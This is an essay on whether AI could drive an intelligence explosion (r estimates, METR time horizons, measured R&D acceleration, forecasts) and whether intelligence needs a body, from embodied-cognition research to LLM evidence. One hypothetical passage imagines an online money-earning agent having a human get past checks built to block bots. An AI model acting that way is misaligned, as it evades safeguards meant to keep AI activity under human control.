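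This argument is weak because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks for a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and AI evaluators have since produced one, the length of the tasks a model can complete. But no one knows whether a task ten times longer takes ten times the intelligence. Both sides of the argument therefore rely on an undefined unit, as Kurzweil does when he writes of a "century of progress."

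### The defence and its estimates

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author answered these objections in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, roughly the one Thorstad attacks, from a weak one. The weak hypothesis is that AI progress will become rapid once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but will not necessarily keep accelerating for long. They argue that this version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety.

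Thorstad objects to replacing the original claim with the weak version. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he called the weak version an entirely different claim and accused its supporters of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said. He is right about the history, since Good, Vinge and Chalmers all meant something stronger. But a growth spurt that stopped at ten times human ability would still leave biological minds well behind, so the weak version is the one that matters for whether machines will surpass them.

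Davidson and his co-author relied on estimates of r in particular kinds of software to support the strong version. Their draft put r at 1.51 for linear programming, a branch of mathematics that finds the best way to share out limited resources, citing a 2024 survey led by Ege Erdil. A reader who checked the survey found a middle estimate of about 1.08 and a 90 percent range from 0.82 to 2.42, whose lower end the draft had misprinted as 0.082. A co-author accepted that the draft contained errors and said he had meant to use the survey's simpler estimates because he distrusted its more complex model. The corrected range favours acceleration but does not rule out a slowdown, and the history of this kind of software may be a poor guide to AI.

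The same reader questioned whether copying an AI system is equivalent to adding researchers, since each new human colleague brings different training and ideas, while a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots. The co-author replied with a thought experiment about duplicating a talented researcher called Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop new interests, while a company that hired people instead would soon run out of equally good candidates.

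Small departures from his assumption make a large difference. If doubling the number of copies gives only 1.74 times the research effort (an exponent of 0.8 rather than 1), r falls to 0.96 in the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and the acceleration disappears. No available estimate of λ or β is precise enough to rule that out.

### What AI systems can do in the laboratory

Nobody can estimate r well from old software, so the better evidence is what happens when AI systems do AI research. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time.

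The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time itself would keep getting shorter.

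In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* against reading too much into an earlier version of the graph, because it covers only software tasks and a system that fails half the time is not reliable. The November update includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Engineers train current models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as it cannot when the task is to choose a research direction.

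Measurements inside companies give much shorter horizons than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and on 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting a curve to those figures puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, though the fit is crude because there are only two points for each month. The October horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the growth since March implies a doubling about every five months.

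Naam emphasises this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasters have based their timelines on tidy tasks, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts required. The crude curve is consistent with his argument, since its 80 percent horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much better at reliably finishing short ones. In research, a failed attempt matters little if someone can easily recognise the one that worked, but a great deal if nobody notices the failure until the training run is over.

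### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The rate of progress tests the feedback more directly than the length of tasks does. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models was not the cause.

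They estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Staff who used the company's best internal model reported an even larger effect, estimating in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

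A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. If half of the work went 12 times faster and the other half did not change, the whole would go 1.85 times faster. Even if the first half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast. Further progress would then depend on how much AI speeds up the other half. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, which is easy to do when imagining work without a tool they use all day.

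Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled what such a figure implies for a researcher's total output when other work limits the gains from faster coding. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work had taken half of everyone's time, even instantaneous coding could only double output. An eightfold rise would be possible only if other work had taken an eighth of the time or less. More plausibly, engineers now write code they would once have thought not worth the effort, and the average value of a line has fallen.

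METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived. It also said it might be exaggerating the speed-up, because progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow in 2023–2025 and the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers.

The public cannot judge most of this because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that one of the METR report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. It also contrasts the report with OpenAI's, which contained more data and showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar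 measure. The two companies may really differ, but until both publish the same measurements, a doubling at one is weak support for a general law about AI research.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. This supports the case for a software feedback loop, which would not have to wait for new chip factories. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage could still slow the loop.

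### Forecasts, and claims that it has already begun

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects the explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she asks for far more and better evidence. In the newsletter essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

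The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Erdil, whose survey supplied the estimates of r, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published two weeks later, he put the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

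Mathematics is the best case for Patel's side, but it is unusual because mathematicians can check a proof once they have it. His forecast depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics in that respect. Some of it does, such as making a training run faster. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that other parts don't yet, but a twenty percent chance within about two years is still a serious possibility.

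Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to intelligence far beyond human levels, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the take-off had begun and that humanity was past the event horizon, and Elon Musk declared in January 2026 that the world had entered the singularity, but neither claim meets that definition. Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement in 2026, "We are not there yet", and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

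The timing doesn't support them either. Altman's essay appeared in June 2025, when Anthropic's models were still improving at what METR treats as the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but that speed-up followed a new training method that human researchers introduced. Musk spoke about three months into the acceleration that METR measured, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the first few months of that acceleration.

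Altman's title suggests a looser meaning of "singularity." He describes progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but any exponential looks that way from any point, including 1960. Kurzweil's definition, an irreversible transformation of human life, is broad enough to include 2025, but it has no threshold that would exclude the spread of electricity.

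## Does intelligence need a body?

An intelligence explosion driven by software can happen only if minds can become very capable inside a computer, without a body that senses the world and acts on it. Theories of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the body and its activity as well as on the brain, and their defenders doubt that such minds are possible. If the most demanding of these theories are right, AI systems will need robot bodies before they can match the full range of human abilities, and anyone who moves into a computer will still need some kind of body.

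### Intelligence as symbol handling

These theories developed in opposition to an idea that guided the first few decades of AI research. In a 1975 lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Such a system stores patterns that stand for things, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that copy, change and erase those expressions. A simple example is a program that stores "the cup is on the table" and works out that moving the table will move the cup. Newell and Simon thought evidence could refute their physical symbol system hypothesis, and they supported it with programs that solved problems and with studies of how people solve them.

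Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis doesn't mention a body. But they also wrote that an expression stands for an object only if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Few programs of the time could do either with real objects such as cups and tables. Typically, a programmer typed in a sentence about a cup, and a person read the answer.

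Functionalism, which holds that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, is compatible with the view that minds need bodies, although it is often associated with the symbol hypothesis. For example, a functionalist who defines pain by its links to injury and wincing includes a body in the definition. Functionalism rules out only the claim that the body must be made of living tissue.

### Why a mind might need a body

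The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled people do not work by following rules. A learner driver may obey an instruction to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver just changes gear and could not list the circumstances that prompted it. Defenders of AI could reply that the driver follows rules unconsciously, but Dreyfus argued that every rule needs further rules for deciding when it applies, and that this regress stops only at know-how nobody has put into words. To recognise something as a chair, for example, people rely on knowing how bodies tire and how knees bend. Having a body supplies this background by making some features of a room matter and letting the rest go unnoticed.

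This argument works well against programs built from hand-written rules but less well against systems that learn from examples. In the 1992 edition of the book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the regress. He then argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had a body like theirs. Researchers can test that prediction on systems that learn mostly from text.

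The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position through engineering. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he described robots built in layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. The lowest layer steers away from obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a higher one sends it towards places it can see. The robot needs no central map because it can check its surroundings as needed. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices in roughly this way.

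Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly easy for a creature that can already see and move about. Life took about three billion years to produce such animals, and far less time to get from them to language and writing. But the time natural selection took is a poor guide to the order in which engineers must work, and programs have since learned to prove theorems without first learning to move about.

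In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed a more radical theory called enaction. They argued that the way an animal moves and senses helps determine which world it lives in, and that its mind does not build an inner picture of a world that is already there. Bees see ultraviolet and humans do not, for example, so the two live among different colours. They drew on an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and gave them light only when they were in pairs on a carousel. One kitten walked, which carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walkers learned to guide their paws by sight, though the passengers caught up within days once they could move freely. This is good evidence that moving helps a young animal learn to use its eyes, but guiding a paw is very different from reasoning.

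In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts from bodily ones through regular metaphors. On their account, people talk of grasping an idea because they have grasped objects, and of prices rising because they have watched piles get higher as they grow. According to *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition* (2021), Johnson also holds that light alone does not fix the categories red, yellow and blue, which depend as well on three kinds of cone in the retina and on the neural circuits that combine their signals. These arguments explain where the concepts came from but leave open whether each person who uses them needs the experience behind them.

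The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more definitions and never to the things the words are about. Any meaning the symbols seem to have is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). Harnad's question is called the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things in the world they are about.

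Harnad proposed a solution to the problem, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes in detail. A system first forms copies of what its senses receive, which let it judge how similar two inputs are. From these it extracts the features that stay constant across, say, all horses, so that it can identify a new horse. The names of such categories are its elementary symbols, and it can build the rest of language by combining them, so only a small vocabulary has to connect directly with the world. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise a zebra at first sight. He proposed that neural networks learn the categories and a symbol system combines their names.

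Harnad's symbol grounding problem grew out of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside take his written replies for a Chinese speaker's. Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad aimed only at symbolic ones, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Harnad would connect the symbols to sensors. On Searle's view, adding cameras and microphones to the room would still not produce understanding, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains. Searle's argument therefore does not support the idea that a robot body would give a computer understanding, since he objects to computation itself.

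### Four different claims

Arguments about embodiment often begin with one of the following claims and end with another.

| Claim | What it holds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Bodies helped intelligence to evolve | Intelligence that evolved in a lineage with no sensing or movement |
| Development | A mind needs a body to become intelligent | A mind that became intelligent without ever having a body |
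| Maintenance | An intelligent mind needs a body to stay intelligent | A person who lost all contact with the body and still thought well |
| Constitution | Bodily processes are part of thinking itself | Thinking that continues unharmed when those processes are absent or blocked |

Brains and bodies evolved together, but this gives little support to the claim that intelligence needs a body. An ability can be used outside the conditions in which it evolved. Human language, for example, evolved among people who met face to face, and people now use it to write to strangers.

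Most experiments on the constitution claim concern the brain, so the claim needs to be divided. Psychologists in this field study "simulation", the reuse of the brain's sensory and motor systems in thinking, as when the word "kick" activates areas that control the leg. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) describe three possibilities: simulation may be necessary for handling concepts, it may help without being necessary, or it may be a side effect that contributes nothing.

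Every human has a living body, so human cases can test only parts of these claims. They can show what happens when someone loses movement, or grows up without hands or sight.

### Losing movement

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the front of the brainstem, which cuts the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. The person remains aware but can usually only blink and move the eyes up and down. The condition is rare. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (2024) reports that in 2021 the registry in Norway, a country of 5.5 million people, listed 51 people with complete or incomplete forms of it.

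Neuropsychologists tested ten almost completely immobile people one to six years after their injury. The patients answered with eye movements, and all of them had normal verbal intelligence. Five had trouble on at least one test of other abilities. Three of those five had further brain damage that could explain it, and the other two showed only weakness or fatigue on one or two tasks. Years of near-total immobility therefore need not damage general intelligence.

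But these patients have not lost their bodies. Pistoia, Carolei and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *Embodied Medicine* that the sensory pathways survive, so patients still feel touch, balance, the position of their limbs and the state of their organs. The researchers also describe selective problems, including difficulty mentally rotating hands and lower accuracy than healthy people in recognising negative facial expressions in others. That fits a modest version of the constitution claim, in which the ability to move contributes to thinking about bodies and faces. However, the same group found an unexpected loss of cortex in related areas, which might explain these problems instead.

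Late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, provides a rarer test. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2008) describes a patient with no reliable movement left who learned new associations through a brain–computer interface and grouped the items into equivalent classes, as healthy people do. The patient may have learned more slowly than a healthy person, but that would be weak evidence against disembodied thought, because about half of people with ALS have cognitive deficits, mostly mild, according to *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2018). The patient's success is more informative, though it is a single case.

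### Growing up without hands

Some neuroscientists have held that people understand an action by silently imitating it in their own motor system. People born without arms have never performed a hand action, so if the theory is right, they should struggle to recognise one.

In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born without typical upper limbs with 27 other adults. The eight recognised actions mimed by an actress on video, such as playing the guitar, as efficiently as everyone else. When animations reduced an actor to a few dots at the joints, the eight were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. The researchers had earlier tested only five of the eight, two of whom did slightly better with arm actions, and had concluded that vision alone could suffice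 even in extreme conditions. They changed their minds after testing three more people and reanalysing the data. They now compare motor experience to lip-reading, which helps most when speech is hard to hear.

In another task, people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand. They take longer when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Psychologists had taken this delay as a sign that people imagine moving their own hand. But a man born without arms was as fast and accurate as other people, and awkward positions slowed him too, according to *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012). So the delay can occur without any experience of moving a hand. He may be unusually good at the task, since Ostarek and Bottini report that people born with one or both hands missing typically take about a second longer than others.

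Results for faces are similarly mixed. Some people whose faces have been paralysed from birth recognise expressions normally, but *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) raises the possibility that they developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. The evidence refutes the idea that people need a particular limb or muscle to understand what others do with theirs. However, everyone in these studies could still see and could move part of their body.

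### Knowing colours without seeing them

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and still mistake yellow for a texture. Colour is a good test of embodied theories because we can perceive it only by sight.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared how 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people sorted the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings had a correlation of 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement. The blind participants did worst on colour, even though the sighted participants found it easiest to put into words, which suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. The blind participants seem to have worked out much about shape and texture from what kind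 of animal each one was, giving bats the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

Such inference has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) found that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be bigger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), a study of gestures and word associations, also found that the two groups share substantial knowledge but differ in fine detail, most of all for animals.

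A person can understand colour without knowing what colour a particular animal is. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues studied this understanding in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). People born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). They could also infer how colour would work for unfamiliar objects from the objects' category alone. Barratt, who described the study for the British Psychological Society, concluded that they had almost certainly learned this through language.

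A defender of embodied cognition could reply that blind people translate colours into something they can sense. Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Ostarek and Bottini answer with two brain-imaging experiments. In sighted people, similar colours produced similar activity in a part of the visual cortex that handles colour. In blind people, this pattern appeared in temporal areas associated with language and abstract knowledge. There is also evidence that some blind people's ratings of colour similarity reproduce the ordinary colour wheel. Ostarek and Bottini therefore reject the view that concepts strictly require sensory simulation. Brain scans show only correlations, so their conclusion is reasonable but not final.

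Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, reasoned that blind people "see" with their hands, so holding their hands behind their backs should make it harder to memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar". They tested 25 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people. As predicted, posture affected memory for these phrases only in the blind group, but holding their hands behind their backs improved it. The researchers still count this as support for sensorimotor grounding, but if a result in either direction counts as support, the experiment is a weak test of the theory.

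Language evidently conveys much of one person's bodily experience to people who have never had it. Harnad's example is someone who has seen horses and stripes and can learn what a zebra is from a description. Blind people learn about colour in a similar way on a larger scale, but they ground their elementary words in touch, hearing and movement. Their understanding of colour shows that a concept doesn't need its matching sense, but it cannot show whether a mind with no senses at all could learn the same things from language, so it doesn't test the strongest form of the development claim.

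### Bodies, or the brain's model of them

When people do have the relevant senses, they seem to use them in thinking. In one experiment that Ostarek and Bottini review, 205 participants judged whether words referred to living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things people know mainly by sight. In a similar experiment with 198 participants, a hand task interfered with words in proportion to how much people handle the things the words name. Turning an object by hand also disrupts imagining a rotation in the opposite direction, according to *Functional coupling of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the default mode network* (2025).

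Evidence from brain damage is less consistent. Many studies found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, also have trouble with words for actions, but a later study with a preregistered design and better-matched words found no such deficit. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away over three years while J.R.'s ability to recognise actions stayed normal. Overall, the evidence favours the middle possibility, that simulation often helps but is not strictly necessary.

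Even stronger evidence that thinking uses visual and motor cortex would not show that it needs arms and legs, because a computer model of a whole brain would include those areas. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who reasoned well but made disastrous decisions bears more directly on the body. He argued that these patients could no longer use bodily signals, such as a tightening stomach, to mark options as good or bad. But he also proposed that the brain can often generate the signal internally, "as if" the body had responded, which would mean that a mind may need a model of its body more than the body itself.

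### The dispute in 2026

Two papers from January 2026 appear to contradict each other about whether general intelligence needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count an agent as intelligent if it has four abilities, and ask what each one requires:

- Motivation requires a way to rank situations as better or worse. Symbols alone have no ranking, so it must come from something outside them.
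- Prediction requires no grounding at all, since language models predict text from statistical patterns.
- Understanding cause and effect requires acting and observing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience requires a ranking of outcomes and a way to reach better ones, which programs have managed in environments as abstract as chess.

None of these requires embodiment, which Ma and Narayanan define as presence in physical space, so they conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus can add a practical grasp of the physical world to the list and reach the opposite conclusion. Ma and Narayanan reply that an agent can achieve its goals in a digital environment without physical intuition. That is true, but such an agent's intelligence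 would be narrower than a human's.

An imaginary language-model agent that earns money online illustrates the argument. It writes software, compares the returns from different jobs, and asks a cooperative human to transfer funds and get past checks designed to block bots. All the ideas must come from the agent, so the help does not make it less intelligent. But the human supplies a body for the tasks that require one, and the agent's language came from people with bodies. The example supports the view that an individual agent can be intelligent without a body of its own, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence could arise where nobody had one.

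In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that every agent whose intelligence nobody disputes has a body, and that complex behaviour appears across evolution, from octopuses and chimpanzees to humans. But all of those agents also have cells, so the same reasoning would make cells necessary for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan reject this kind of inference and treat survival as one difficult, long-running goal among others that could call for intelligence. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that bodies may be the key to moving from "simulated" to "actual" general intelligence. Without a test that separates the two, anyone could dismiss any capable program without a body as simulated, which would make the hypothesis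 impossible to refute.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it receives information through sensors and acts on its surroundings, so a program in a virtual world can qualify. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment in terms of physical space, which excludes such a program. The rest of the disagreement is about physics. The workshop's embodied agent normally has a shape and deals with the physical constraints of its world, while the agent that earns money online has no shape and faces no such constraints. Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably become intelligent first through embodiment, because rich digital environments are hard to build.

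*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a July review by a lawyer in New Delhi, takes a position between these two papers. Drawing on anthropology and economics as well as AI research, Bakshi finds converging evidence that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but judges that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and we cannot tell from one example what intelligence requires and what humans just happen to have. The same problem affects *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), which lists embodiment among the essential ingredients of symphonies and scientific theories.

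Bakshi holds that bodily grounding provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. Studies of blindness make even this uncertain, because the structure of colour is something one would expect language to miss.

### Would a simulated body be enough?

Some versions of uploading would give a person a simulated body in a simulated environment. Newell and Simon's hypothesis requires no body, so a simulated one would do no harm. A functionalist would accept one that preserved the right causal organisation. Lakoff and Johnson's theory seems to allow it too, provided the body has hands, weight and an upright posture, since the metaphors come from these. A very different body should gradually produce different concepts, which matters to anyone hoping to upload and then take a new shape.

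Dreyfus and Brooks had practical objections to simulated worlds. Dreyfus complained that the miniature worlds of early AI, such as a table of coloured blocks, contained only what their designers had judged relevant. Brooks warned that researchers who avoid real sensing and action can easily deceive themselves about what they have built. Better simulations have weakened both objections but not removed them. Bakshi notes that control programs trained in many randomised simulations still transfer imperfectly to real robots, because no finite set of simulations reproduces everything that happens in the physical world.

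Harnad argued that symbols can be grounded only through real sensors. A computer that simulates a robot in a room is, in his view, still only manipulating symbols that people interpret as a robot and a room. The simulated robot senses nothing, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly. One possible reply is that the robot's symbols are grounded in the simulated room, whose objects affect it and respond to it. It would then know about its own world, and could talk about ours to the extent that the two are alike. An uploaded person would have an advantage over such a robot, having already learned the word "cup" from real cups.

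Versions of enaction differ on what intelligence requires. *The Embodied Mind* used Bittorio, a ring of simulated cells that came to respond to certain patterns in a random environment, to show how a creature and its world can shape each other. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson tied minds more closely to living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves to survive. A simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, and neither do an ordinary robot's motors, so on this version a machine would need something close to life as well as a body to have a mind.

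## What do AI systems without bodies show?

Everyone in the studies of paralysis, missing limbs and blindness had a living body and at least some working senses. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have neither. They learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, often with images added, and this requires no limbs, hunger or surroundings. If intelligence needs a body, these systems should be unable to do some kinds of tasks, and those tasks should show what a body contributes.

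### Mathematics without a body

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how evenly the prime numbers fall among the whole numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had passed it.

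thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Alpöge's note on who did what. Alpöge chose the approach. Two ideas, one of them new, had worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards a realistic counterpart. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example concerns an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a related version of the hypothesis by using zeros that count several times over. Ordinary whole numbers offer no obvious way to do this. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and for a sum of length X it proposed a chain √X links long. Alpöge expected that one line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

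Alpöge has a body and he set the direction, which complicates the test. But he cannot have supplied mathematics he did not know, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his knowledge. It adds that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

The proof followed six months of similar results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists two by OpenAI. In May its model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People first learn about distance and flowing water through their bodies, but the solutions needed only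 the definitions. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once.

One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The November proof looked completely different to him at first glance. So the idea that models only rearrange what mathematicians have already written fits the October proof better than the November one.

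The models are strong in software too, as METR's time horizons showed. Mathematics and software both have exact rules, and a computer can check the answers. A program can therefore act, see what changes and rank the outcomes without being in physical space, which is much of what Ma and Narayanan said an intelligent agent needs. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach far beyond such abstract domains. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

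### Do models have human concepts?

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by thousands of people with ratings by AI models. Some scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily people can picture it. Others covered how much people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, or through movements of five body parts. Two models from OpenAI and two from Google rated the same words under matching instructions.

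The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as one person agrees with another. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Most of these came from GPT-4, the strongest model, which met the standard on 13 of the 18 scales, including four senses and two kinds of movement. The other three models together met it 9 times out of 54, and never for a sense or a movement. The paper's title describes these weaker models better than it describes GPT-4. But even GPT-4 did worst on movement when the researchers compared how the ratings arranged words relative to one another.

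Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from pictures and text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, learned from text alone. The gains were largest on the scales most closely linked to vision. How closely a scale was linked to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in gains between OpenAI's two models and 26 percent between Google's. But GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap with individual people for taste, and pictures carry little information about taste, so something besides images must have contributed. Outsiders cannot separate the causes because the companies do not publish how they train their models.

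Movement was the hardest area for the models. Xu and her co-authors suggest that people may describe movement less often in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More or better data could fix only the first problem.

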